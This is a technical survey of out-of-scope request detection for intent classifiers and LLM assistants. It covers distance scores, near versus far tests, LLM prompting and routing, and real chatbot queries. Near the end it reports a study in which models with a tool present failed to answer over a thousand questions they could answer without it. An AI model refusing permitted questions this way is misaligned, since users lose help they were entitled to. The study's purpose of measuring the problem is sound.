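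In the IMDB row, however, both datasets contain positive and negative film reviews, so the detector is rejecting texts whose labels the classifier supports. The AUROC of 99.6% measures sensitivity to the source of the text, including the obvious difference in length. Untuned embeddings could likewise place "yo whats left in my checking" far from a bank's tidy training sentences, and the detector could then reject it. Uppaal and colleagues did not test this on intents.

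When only the categories changed, the Mahalanobis distance on untuned embeddings performed close to guessing. Before fine-tuning, the news categories overlapped heavily. Their centres were on average only 3 degrees apart, while articles lay about 9 degrees from the centre of their own category. After one pass of fine-tuning, the centres were about 89 degrees apart and articles lay about 34 degrees from their own centre.

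The near test remained hard after fine-tuning. With the threshold set to accept 95% of supported articles, nearest-neighbour distance still accepted 46.5% of the articles from withheld categories, down from 84.5% before fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues deliberately kept categories with similar meanings on the same side of the split, so a bank that supports only one of two closely related intents would probably face a harder test.

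The amount of fine-tuning also affects detection. One version of the model continued its pretraining on the 20 Newsgroups texts before learning the labels. Between the first and tenth passes of fine-tuning, its accuracy rose from 80.7% to 86.1%, while the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance against RTE fell from 95.5% to 91.9%. The researchers recommend stopping early to keep both figures acceptable. That advice suits a system that mainly receives texts unlike its training data. On withheld news categories, fine-tuning improved detection regardless of the training loss, so a developer worried about requests that resemble supported ones has less reason to stop early.

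Contrastive training, which had helped Zeng and colleagues with intents, made almost no difference here. With embeddings from a slightly later layer, nearest-neighbour distance scored 92.7% after contrastive training and 92.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. (The main results table gives identical figures for both in all eight columns, which looks like a copying error.)

### A score from inside the network

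*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, by Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, tests meaning and source side by side with a different kind of score. A transformer such as RoBERTa passes a text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one vector into the next. If h_l is the vector at layer l, the score is

φ_l(x) = Σ_i Σ_j (∂h_{l+1,i} / ∂h_{l,j})².

A method called BLOOD adds up how strongly each component of the next vector reacts to a tiny change in each component of the current one. A high total means the transformation is abrupt, which suggests that the text is out of scope. The researchers found that fine-tuning usually smooths the transformations around supported texts and leaves the others largely unchanged. BLOOD needs the model's weights but no training data, which is convenient for a model that someone else has trained.

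For the change of meaning, they trained on the even-numbered classes of 20 Newsgroups and tested on the odd-numbered ones. For the change of source, they trained on SST-2 and tested on Yelp. These are the AUROC figures:

| Score | RoBERTa, new topics | RoBERTa, new source | ELECTRA, new topics | ELECTRA, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOD, last layer | 61.6% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 59.4% |
| MSP | 69.5% | 54.3% | 63.2% | 43.0% |
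| Energy | 69.4% | 50.2% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 72.0% | 59.4% | 64.2% | 39.3% |

BLOOD was the best score for the new source and, when used with RoBERTa, the worst of these four for the new topics. The pattern matches what Arora and colleagues found for likelihood and confidence. A result below 50% means that a score tends to rate the foreign texts as more familiar than the supported ones. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that Yelp's longer reviews make the classifier more confident because they contain more clues to the reviewer's verdict. The comparison did not include a language model's likelihood, which had reached 98.7% on the same pair of datasets in Arora and colleagues' study.

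The topic test is unusually close to the problem of related intents. In the dataset's usual alphabetical numbering, the group on IBM-compatible hardware is odd and the group on Mac hardware is even. Baseball and hockey are also split between odd and even, as are cars and motorcycles. The classifier is therefore trained on one member of each pair and has to reject the other. No score in the study exceeded 72%.

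The same paper includes a far test, with all 20 newsgroups as the supported data and varied sentences from a large general corpus as the outside texts. With RoBERTa, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 90.7% on this test and MSP had 77.5%. On the near test, the Mahalanobis distance scored about 19 points lower and MSP eight points lower. Some of that difference may come from the supported classes, which also changed.

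### The near-far gap in image classification

Image researchers noticed the same gap. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), credit the distinction between near and far tasks to Winkens and colleagues (2020). Their main example is a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The best detectors of the time reached an AUROC of about 99% on a far test, photographs of house numbers, but the best published result on a near test, the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, was about 85%.

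Winkens and colleagues also proposed a way to measure nearness, which *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) describes and uses. The confusion log probability of a supported class k is

CLP_k = log[(1/|D|) Σₓ c_k(x)],

where D is the set of outside images and c_k(x) is the average probability that several classifiers give class k for image x. The 2022 paper draws the line between near and far at 6.5, apparently leaving out the minus sign of the logarithm. A value of −6.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.15%. Averages that low for every supported class are possible only if the classifiers can also choose the outside classes. Otherwise, the probabilities of 100 supported classes would have to sum to one, and at least one class would average 1% or more.

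The measure could replace human judgement in intent experiments. A researcher could train classifiers on all 15 of CLINC150's banking intents and record how much probability they assign to "bill_balance" for questions about due dates. This would rank the withheld intents by how closely they resemble supported ones before any detector is tested. However, it would not distinguish similarity from faulty labels, since both can lead classifiers to confuse intents.

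Fort and colleagues raised the near result from 85% to 96% by fine-tuning networks already trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. The table shows their results for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. ViT is an image network built like a language transformer, and BiT is an older, convolutional design.

| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
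|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| BiT, larger | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| ViT, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |
| ViT, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| ViT | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| ViT combined with a convolutional network | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |

Pretraining alone does not explain the gain, because the smaller BiT network had the same kind of pretraining and scored below the earlier record. Labels in pretraining also helped. Two of the ViT networks had nearly the same accuracy, but the one pretrained on labelled images was about four points better at detecting CIFAR-10. ImageNet-21k almost certainly includes dogs, trucks and aeroplanes, so that network was probably trained on labelled examples of the "unknown" classes. Similarly, a text model has been trained on text about due dates before a bank fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning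 on the bank's intents may or may not preserve that knowledge.

The researchers also sorted the two sets of photographs by hand and estimated their own AUROC at 96%. So by 2021 the best networks had matched people on this near test, but the same approach scored around 98% or higher on far tests.

Two of their other experiments suggest how a developer could use partial knowledge of unsupported requests. One example image of each outside class raised AUROC to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%. With CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, they supplied only the names of the outside classes and reached 94.8% without fine-tuning. For a bank, the equivalent would be a list of related services that its assistant does not offer. Such a list is easy to write, but it does not help detect requests for services that nobody thought to include.

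Labels for the supported classes help near detection in images as they do in text. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, a 2024 paper, compares networks trained with and without them. With CIFAR-10 as the supported data and CIFAR-100 outside, labels raised the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance from 82.0% to 90.9%, and with the roles reversed, from 58.6% to 74.3%. In 2025 experiments with DINOv2, a newer image network, Yang and colleagues found a similar gain from fine-tuning on withheld classes, but only to 75.8%. The near-far gap has therefore not disappeared with newer pretrained models.

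### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance works well on images that are very different from the supported ones but often fails on similar ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) traced the failure to directions unrelated to the classes in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They split the distance into one term per direction, in order of variance. With CIFAR-100 as the supported data, CIFAR-10 images stood out in the 120 directions of greatest variance. Supported and outside images had similar distances in the remaining directions, but there were so many of these that their sum outweighed the first 120.

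Their remedy subtracts a second distance:

RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD₀(z).

MD_k is the usual Mahalanobis distance from an embedding z to the centre of class k. MD₀ is the distance from z to the centre of all the training data, scaled by the spread of that data regardless of class. RMD_k is MD_k − MD₀, and the score is the smallest RMD_k across the classes. A high score suggests that the request is out of scope. Apart from constants, RMD_k compares how probable the embedding is under class k with how probable it is under the training data as a whole.

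Suppose an assistant has two equally common intents, centred at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the requests for each intent have a variance of 1 along both axes. Together, the requests have a mean of (0, 0), a variance of 10 along the first axis and a variance of 1 along the second.

| Request | Position | MD to nearest intent | MD₀ | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, ordinary | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
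| Supported, odd wording | (3, 3) | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| Unsupported | (5, 0) | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The plain distance ranks the oddly worded request as the most suspicious. The relative distance cancels the contribution of the second axis, along which the intents do not differ, and ranks the unsupported request first.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CLINC150 as well as on images, which allows a direct comparison:

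| Test | Plain distance | Relative distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, no pretraining | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ViT before fine-tuning | 67.2% | 79.9% | – |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ViT after fine-tuning | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| CLINC150, BERT before fine-tuning | 75.5% | 92.0% | – |
| CLINC150, BERT after fine-tuning | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

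The plain distance is also weak on text, but in this comparison only before fine-tuning. After BERT was fine-tuned on the intents, the relative version did slightly worse than the plain one. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the directions that do not help distinguish classes. The news results of Uppaal and colleagues are consistent with this, since the plain distance's score rose from 55.0% to 87.7% with fine-tuning.

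Ren and colleagues count CLINC150 as a test of out-of-scope requests that resemble supported ones, but hardly any of its out-of-scope queries resemble a bank's intents. Their results therefore don't show how the relative distance would handle requests for a banking intent withheld from training.

It may not help with the water-bill question. If no supported request asks for a date, the direction that represents dates has the same small variance within each intent as across all the data. A request that stands out only in that direction is like the point (3, 3) in the example, because the relative distance cancels the part that distinguishes it from supported requests. The plain distance would keep that part and give it a large weight. The method thus relies on unsupported requests differing from supported ones in the same directions in which the supported ones differ from each other.

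Podolskiy and colleagues found that, with fine-tuned RoBERTa, CLINC150's out-of-scope queries stood out in the directions of *least* variance, beyond the 150th, which is the opposite of the pattern in CIFAR. The difference may come from the kinds of data and training, or from how close the outside examples are to the supported ones. Repeating the analysis with withheld banking intents on the same fine-tuned model would show whether closeness is responsible. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still describes near examples as a frequent failure of the plain distance. It also describes the relative version as less effective in high-dimensional settings, but this is a remark about earlier work, not a new test.

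### Where requests differ from photographs

Zhang and colleagues measured the near-far gap directly in their banking experiment, so intent research doesn't need to rely on image results for it. The benefit of pretraining for near requests is more of an inference, because all five models in that experiment were pretrained, and Podolskiy and colleagues compared RoBERTa with simpler classifiers on the mixed queries of CLINC150. A direct test would train the same network with and without pretraining and compare its recall on withheld intents.

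The image results may also overstate how well detection would work on text, because changing the class of a photograph usually changes much of what is visible. A dog differs from a cat in its outline, face and fur. "How much is my water bill" and "when is my water bill" differ only in their opening words and share the rest, including the most distinctive word. The best image detectors reached 96% on CIFAR-10, while confidence was 63.7% on the minimally edited film reviews, the closest text equivalent so far. These figures come from different models and tasks, so they show only that success on near images does not guarantee success on near text.

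An advantage of text for experimenters is that a writer can change style and meaning separately with little effort. If a bank supports questions about the amount of a bill but not its due date, four invented requests can cover both topics, each in two styles.

| | Tidy wording | Slang |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | how much is my water bill | yo whats the damage on the water bill |
| Unsupported | what day is my water bill due | yo when they want the water money |

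A good detector rejects the requests in the bottom row, while one that is mainly sensitive to style rejects those in the right-hand column. The second detector's errors could go unnoticed in a test where all the unsupported requests also come from a new source. Experiments by Arora, Uppaal, Jelenić and their colleagues change either the classes or the source, using different datasets for each, so they cannot measure both effects on one classifier. With requests like these, a researcher could report false alarms for the top row and recall for the bottom row for each style.

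Outside classes are also chosen differently for images and for text. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are existing collections whose classes are related only by chance. CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks, which are close to CIFAR-10's trucks, but nothing as close to its ships. In an assistant, the close cases follow from decisions about the product. A bank may let customers block a card but not unblock it, or see a balance but not transfer it, and customers who use one service will naturally ask for the other. An average over ten image classes shows little about how a detector handles such a pair.

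## Tests of large language models as out-of-scope detectors

Large language models (LLMs) can detect out-of-scope requests. Sali and Toraman, for example, used GPT-4o to check banking requests. The four main methods are to give the model a list of intents with a "none of these" option, measure distances between its embeddings, fine-tune it on the supported intents, or call it only when a smaller classifier is uncertain. Most of the detailed evidence concerns models released between 2023 and early 2025, and few of the studies separate out-of-scope requests that resemble supported ones from those that don't.

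### Prompting with a list of intents

A prompted detector rejects a request by writing a word. *Beyond the Known* gives the model a list of the supported intents and has it answer with the one that fits, or with "unknown". The detector has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who wants fewer false alarms has to reword the prompt.

The study tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. One experiment kept 20 unsupported intents fixed and varied the number of supported ones. The table compares ChatGPT's out-of-scope (OOS) recall with that of a classifier fine-tuned on the supported intents.

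| Supported intents | ChatGPT, intent names only | ChatGPT, five examples per intent | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 79.5% | 89.1% |
| 20 | 48.5% | 65.8% | 87.9% |
| 30 | 30.6% | 47.6% | 78.1% |
| 40 | 31.9% | 32.8% | 77.3% |

Each extra intent gives the model another label that may almost fit an out-of-scope request. For example, when a customer asked the out-of-scope question of whether a top-up had been cancelled, ChatGPT chose the intent for charges on top-ups by bank transfer. With 20 supported intents, GPT-4 classified 87.5% of supported requests correctly, compared with ChatGPT's 74.8%, but its OOS recall was only one point higher.

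Recall also depends on how the prompt is written. With Llama 2, an open model, it fell from 49.5% to 42.0% when the prompt required a reason before the answer, and to 33.4% when the researchers reordered the prompt's parts. With all 150 CLINC150 intents in the prompt, ChatGPT answered about 8.5% of test queries with an unlisted intent, such as "math" for a question about prime numbers. The study counts this as a failure, but a program that treats every unlisted label as a rejection would handle that query correctly.

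In a controlled experiment, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) found that broad intents cause a similar problem (*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*; this is a different Arora from the one who separated semantic from background shift). They wrote 20 narrow shopping intents, some of which differ very little. "Show laptop with 8gb RAM" asks for a recommendation, while "does this laptop have 8gb RAM" asks about one product. They then merged up to five narrow intents into a broader one and treated between one and five of the resulting intents as supported. As the supported intents became broader or more numerous, the LLMs' AUROC fell more than a small fine-tuned sentence encoder's. The LLMs' accuracy on supported requests hardly changed with breadth, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would miss the problem.

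The comparison of AUROC is not quite fair to the LLMs. They give a yes-or-no answer, and for such an answer

AUROC = ½ (OOS recall + share of supported requests accepted).

An LLM that rejects 60% of out-of-scope requests and accepts 95% of supported ones scores 77.5%, the average of the two rates. The encoder produces a graded score, so it also gets credit for ranking requests well on either side of a threshold. Lacking a graded score lowers the LLMs' results, but it is less clear that this explains their steeper decline.

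Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model, does better on CLINC150. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave it the names of the 150 intents but no examples. It rejected 85.6% of the OOS queries, while a RoBERTa classifier trained with a 151st intent rejected 58.1%. The published F1 scores imply that Haiku also rejected about 158 of the 4,500 supported queries and RoBERTa only about 11. Results from Podolskiy and colleagues (2021) suggest that RoBERTa could probably have caught many more OOS queries with a stricter rule for accepting queries. Haiku's advantage is that it needs no training data, but its median response time was about a second, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa.

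Rodrigues and Vas do not separate near queries from far ones, so Haiku's higher recall is not evidence about near requests in particular. No intent-detection result that makes this separation has been found for any 2026 model.

### Embeddings and fine-tuned models

A detector that uses an LLM as an embedder rejects requests by applying a threshold to a distance, as one using BERT does. The model's input doesn't include the list of intents, so a vague description can't cause errors. A long list still affects detection because it leaves less empty space between the supported intents, and a broad intent's examples are spread over a wider area.

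In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested the open LLaMA models. (A different group proposed the energy score.) For the near test, they treated half of CLINC150's banking intents as supported and withheld the rest. For the far test, they treated film-review sentences as supported and texts such as news posts and general questions as out of scope. The table gives results for cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings. The last column is the share of withheld banking requests that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of supported ones.

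| Model | AUROC, far | AUROC, near | Near requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, not fine-tuned | 99.0% | 89.1% | 58.7% |
| LLaMA-65B, not fine-tuned | 99.0% | 95.6% | 20.0% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 96.4% | 14.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 96.2% | 79.3% | – |

Model size made no difference on the far test, where even the smallest model was nearly perfect, but it helped a lot on the near test. Fine-tuning the 7B model helped even more, and five examples per intent were enough to reach 96.2%. The two tests have different supported classes, so the gap in results is not due to nearness alone.

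The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to write the name of the correct intent after each request. They then computed an MSP score from the probability of the first token of each intent's name. On the near test, this method scored 93.6%, slightly below cosine distance. Unless the training data includes examples labelled OOS, a model fine-tuned this way has no label for out-of-scope requests and needs a threshold to reject them.

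The remaining errors resemble the water-bill case. When account balances were supported and bill balances were withheld, RoBERTa accepted most requests like "what are my bills this month". LLaMA rejected most of them but accepted "what is the balance on my bills".

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the embedding space. RoBERTa's embeddings of banking requests all pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.55 for LLaMA's. This explanation is plausible for models without fine-tuning, but it accounts less well for the errors of fine-tuned RoBERTa, because Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning on CLINC150 placed the centres of RoBERTa's intents almost at right angles to one another. LLaMA was also trained on much more text, which may matter more than the geometry.

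Larger models are not always better detectors. When Shaheen and Mendelson's detector used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 instead of the 2-billion-parameter version, AUROC rose from 73.9% to 83.6% on CLINC150's OOS queries but fell from 97.0% to 90.0% on withheld SNIPS intents. The paper dates from 2026, but Gemma 2 was released in 2024.

Arora and colleagues combined prompting with embeddings. They made Mistral-7B choose a supported intent, with no option to reject. They then compared the model's internal representation of the request with those of the chosen intent's training examples, and rejected the request if the average similarity was too low. On queries to a fitness retailer's chatbot, OOS recall rose from 37.6% to 78.2%, but accuracy on supported queries fell from 86.3% to 73.6%. On queries to a gaming company's chatbot, recall reached 95.0%, but accuracy on supported queries was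 only 41.1%.

### Calling the LLM only when a classifier is uncertain

An LLM costs more and responds more slowly than a small classifier, so several systems send it only the difficult requests. Arora and colleagues ran their sentence encoder up to 20 times per request, each time switching off a random tenth of the units in some layers, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. If the runs predicted different intents, the system sent the request to an LLM. Across six datasets, Claude 3 Haiku alone had an average F1 of 73.6% and took 2.3 seconds per request. With ten encoder runs per request, the combined system had an F1 of 69.6% and took 1.0 second, while the encoder alone had 65.8% and took 0.03 seconds.

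Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, replaced the repeated runs with a single measurement. Their system handles a request as follows:

1. DistilBERT, trained only on supported intents, ranks those intents by probability.
2. A clustering method measures how unfamiliar the request's embedding is. In training, it learns a set of reference vectors that it can combine to reproduce the embeddings of supported requests. For a new request, the uncertainty s is the error left after the best reproduction.
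3. If s is no greater than a threshold τ, the system accepts DistilBERT's top intent. If s is greater, the request goes to Llama 3.1 8B, an open LLM.
4. Llama reads descriptions of DistilBERT's three most probable intents and chooses one of them or "out of scope".

Llama is given only three candidate intents, so a long list can cause errors only if those three are poorly chosen. The intent descriptions matter more. For the public datasets, GPT-3.5 wrote them from each intent's name and training examples. If it had described "bill_balance" as "questions about a customer's bills", Llama could reasonably have accepted a question about the due date.

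The researchers fine-tuned Llama on five requests per intent, using each request twice. They paired one copy with DistilBERT's candidates and the correct intent as the answer, and the other with three randomly chosen wrong intents and "out of scope" as the answer. This creates OOS examples without collecting OOS requests, but most are easy. With 42 intents, as in the company's own data, a request's most similar wrong intent appears in only about 7% (3 in 41) of these examples. The training data therefore contains few examples of rejecting a request when a description almost fits.

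The researchers tested thresholds of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which send progressively more requests to Llama. The table shows the average F1 on three public datasets of chatbot queries and the F1 on the company's own data.

| Requests sent to Llama | Public data, Llama fine-tuned | Public data, not fine-tuned | Company data, Llama fine-tuned | Company data, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest (τ = 0.15) | 72.2% | 60.7% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
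| More (τ = 0.10) | 75.2% | 62.4% | 85.7% | 82.6% |
| Most (τ = 0.05) | 76.1% | 62.8% | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| All | 75.7% | 62.3% | 85.0% | 74.8% |

With a fine-tuned Llama, routing worked about as well as sending the model every request. Routing also slightly outperformed the best earlier result the paper cites for the public data, 75.2% from the two-step Mistral method. Rejection was still unreliable. When Llama received all the company's requests, fine-tuning raised its OOS recall from 40.3% to 69.8%, but precision stayed at about 51%, so nearly half of its rejections were mistaken.

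The paper plots how many requests each threshold routes but reports no response times or prices. The threshold that routes the most requests gave the best public results. Xu and colleagues, who mistakenly describe this system as using dropout, object that its routing becomes unstable when the distribution of requests drifts. This concern is reasonable for fixed thresholds, because a drift towards unfamiliar wording could send far more traffic to the expensive model.

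### Why confident errors never reach the LLM

DistilBERT has no OOS label in this design, so the system accepts every request it doesn't route. Its recall is therefore a product:

OOS recall = P(routed | OOS) × P(LLM rejects | routed, OOS).

Even a perfect LLM can only raise the second factor to 1. The water-bill question has an embedding close to those of "bill_balance" requests, so the reference vectors for that intent should reproduce it with little error. If the error were 0.03, DistilBERT would handle the request even at the lowest threshold, and the customer would get the amount of the bill instead of the date. Llama's ability to distinguish the two would not help, because the request would never reach it.

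Lowering the threshold would send more out-of-scope requests to the large language model, but it would also send so many supported ones that the savings would be lost. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a distance rule strict enough to route the water-bill question to the model would also route about 78% of genuine "bill_balance" requests.

Zaera and colleagues measured the first factor for all OOS requests together. Depending on the threshold, the system sent Llama 70% to 96% of them on the fitness retailer's data, 84% to 98% on a mattress seller's and 79% to 98% on the gaming company's, so up to 30% never reached it. The paper doesn't report which requests these were or how closely they resembled supported intents, so it doesn't test whether near requests fail to reach Llama.

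A high overall share can hide such a failure. Suppose 90 of 100 OOS requests are far and 10 are near, and the system routes all the far ones but only six of the near ones. It routes 96% overall, the same as the best result on the retailer's data, but can catch at most 60% of the near requests. To test this directly, researchers could withhold an intent such as "bill_due" and report how many of its requests the system routes.

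At the lowest threshold, though, Llama was the main source of error. The system then rejected 74.4% of OOS requests on the retailer's data. If the router sent Llama 96% of all OOS requests, it missed only four of every 100, while Llama accepted about 22. Some of those 22 may also be near requests, and better descriptions or harder training examples might help with them.

### Conversations with several speakers

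In another routing study, the LLM made OOS detection worse in several cases. Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, fine-tuned BERT five times on ten examples per intent, each time with a different random seed. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the five models' probabilities, with a threshold of 0.10 or 0.12 depending on the dataset. The BERT-only system treated requests above the threshold as out of scope. The combined system sent them to an LLM, which also received the three preceding utterances and labeled each request with an intent or "UNK".

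This measure detects disagreement among models, so it misses errors they share. If five models gave "bill_balance" probabilities of 0.93, 0.95, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.93 for the water-bill question, the standard deviation would be only 0.01, and the system would accept the wrong label. It would also accept a request if all five gave the label a probability of 0.30, although none was confident.

The LLMs were Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Besides plain routing, the researchers tried shortening the list of intents in the prompt. They added up BERT's probabilities, starting with the most probable intent, and kept only the intents needed to reach 0.85. For example, if the probabilities were 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, the prompt would list the first three intents. The short list contained the correct intent for slightly more than 90% of supported requests,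 so the LLM was bound to get most of the others wrong.

One dataset consists of conversations between visitors and a hospital's receptionist robot, with eight supported intents. The counts for its 160 test utterances, 27 of which were out of scope, are reconstructed from the published percentages. BERT alone rejected 23 of those 27, but also 63 of the 133 supported ones. Each cell in the table gives the number of out-of-scope utterances rejected, then the number of supported utterances rejected.

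| System | Mixtral | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 3 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 7 and 5 |
| BERT, then LLM with full list | 2 and 1 | 0 and unknown | 6 and 3 |
| BERT, then LLM with short list | 15 and 32 | 2 and 4 | 9 and 4 |

With the same threshold, adding an LLM can only lower BERT's OOS recall, because the LLM receives exactly the requests that BERT would have rejected and accepts some of them. The benefit is that some of the requests it accepts are supported ones that BERT would have rejected by mistake. DeepSeek-R1 with the short list had the best OOS F1, at 45.0% against BERT's 40.7%, because it wrongly rejected far fewer supported requests, but it still missed 18 of the 27 OOS utterances.

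Castillo-López and colleagues suspect that rejection is harder for LLMs when there are more supported intents. The short list helped on this dataset, but Llama 3 on its own missed 26 of 27 OOS utterances with only eight intents, so a long list can't be the only cause of missed rejections. When the researchers adapted the data, they labeled rare or irrelevant intents as OOS, and some of those may be close to supported ones. They don't report separate results for OOS utterances that are near to supported intents and those that are far from them.

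The time saved depends on how many requests BERT handles without the LLM. BERT sent only 86 of the 160 utterances to the LLM, which cut the average response time from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds with Mixtral and from 4.0 to 2.2 seconds with Llama 3.

The other dataset, dialogue from television shows with 30 intents, was difficult even for human annotators, who had an OOS F1 of 62.8%. BERT alone reached 49.4%, which is lower than the score of about 55% from rejecting everything, since about 38% of the dataset is out of scope. The three LLMs scored between 11.6% and 38.7% on their own, and routing lowered all three scores.

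### When none of the available tools fits

LLMs increasingly choose among tools, such as a database search or a payment function, instead of intents. Arora and colleagues describe intent detection as a way to choose the right tool, and Shaheen and Mendelson treat deciding whether a request suits a given agent as out-of-distribution detection. Most tests of tool use use the term "irrelevance" and don't refer to intents, but they also measure whether a model detects that no available tool fits the request.

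*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports a test in which every available tool was irrelevant to the request. Leading models avoided calling a tool 80.2% of the time on average, and error rates among open-source models were as high as 37.5%. These averages may hide a gap between requests that resemble supported ones and requests that don't. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) notes that irrelevant requests in such tests usually don't fit the tool's parameters either, which makes them easier to spot. In its own example, a user asks about PlayStation games, but the tool looks up Nintendo Switch games, so the details of the request fit the tool's input fields even though the tool can't answer it. The paper hypothesizes that this fit strongly influences a model's decision to call the tool, much as shared wording influences an intent classifier.

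Results from *Skill-Use* (2026) are consistent with that idea. The study tested six models on 53 tasks that were outside the scope of the available "skills", which are packages of instructions that an agent can load. The tasks that every model handled correctly contained a clear cue, such as the name of the wrong software framework. Results differed between models on only nine tasks, and most of the inappropriate skill uses came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The study didn't grade tasks by their similarity to supported ones, so its evidence about near cases is suggestive at best.

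A model can also recognise that a tool doesn't apply and then wrongly refuse to help. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tests questions from a tool's own domain that the tool can't answer but the model can. It asks each question with and without the tool, so any change in the answer rate is due to the tool's presence. With the tool present, models failed to answer 1,056 questions that they had answered without it. When a successful tool call came earlier in the conversation, they answered 410 of those questions but stopped answering 232 others. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 percentage points, but models then sometimes failed to use the tool when they needed it.

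## Evidence from real user queries and deployed assistants

Crowd workers and language models wrote most of the requests in the experiments so far. In *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) instead collected messages that customers sent to three live chatbots, run by a mattress seller, a fitness-supplement retailer and an online gaming company. Between 42% and 72% of the messages were out of scope, depending on the chatbot, compared with 18% of the queries in CLINC150's test set. Other deployed systems have much lower shares. None of the studies in this section measures how many real out-of-scope requests resemble supported ones.

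### Messages to three live chatbots

Domain experts wrote the training queries for HINT3 after studying what users had asked. Each chatbot has 328 to 600 training queries covering 21 to 59 intents, with no out-of-scope examples. The test queries are the first messages that users sent over 15 days. Annotators agreed on the label for only 73% to 80% of them, and domain experts settled the rest. Arora and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on intents that overlapped at different levels of detail. For example, "20 % discount available on emi" (payment by instalments) belongs to the supported intent for offers, but a question about a 20% discount during lockdown counts as out of scope.

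The annotators also marked every message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as OOS, even if it asked for something the chatbot supported. The true OOS shares are therefore probably lower under the definition used here, but the paper doesn't report how many such messages there were.

The researchers tested four commercial or open platforms and a BERT classifier. One platform, Haptik, belongs to their employer. The table shows the share of supported requests that each system classified correctly with a confidence threshold of 0.1, which rejects very few requests.

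| System | Mattresses | Fitness supplements | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogflow | 73.1% | 75.0% | 59.6% |
| Rasa | 69.2% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| LUIS (Microsoft) | 59.3% | 72.5% | 48.0% |
| Haptik | 72.2% | 80.3% | 66.5% |
| BERT | 73.5% | 83.6% | 58.5% |

Such systems often exceed 90% on CLINC150. The gap may be due to the wording of real queries, but it could also be due to smaller training sets. CLINC150 has 100 training queries per intent, while the HINT3 chatbots average between 8 and 21.

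With out-of-scope queries included, the best overall accuracy on each dataset was in the low 70s. A system that rejected every message to the gaming chatbot would do about as well, with 72%. However, such a system would have a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0, while the platforms' best coefficients were between 0.4 and 0.6. A perfect system would score 1.

Some of the errors involved requests that resembled supported ones. A customer asked the mattress seller, "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?" All four platforms assigned it the intent for checking whether the company delivers to a given postcode. The chatbot had no intent for delivery during a lockdown, and nobody writing its training data before the pandemic could have foreseen the question.

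### A detector for a commercial platform

*Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* describes a detector for an IBM platform on which more than 10,000 customers build chatbots. The detector has to train within a minute and answer within ten milliseconds. The paper separates near from far requests by domain, as Zhang and colleagues do. For a chatbot that helps people buy phones, a question about the latest Galaxy model is near, while one about galaxies of stars is far, even though the two share a word.

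IBM's method lowers the intent classifier's confidence according to the cosine distance x between the request and the nearest training example:

final confidence = (1 − f(x)) × confidence,

where f(x) = x if x is at least 0.5, and f(x) = sigmoid(a(x − 0.5)) otherwise. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), makes the discount small for close requests, and a is a constant that developers can tune. By default, the platform rejects a request if its final confidence is below 0.2.

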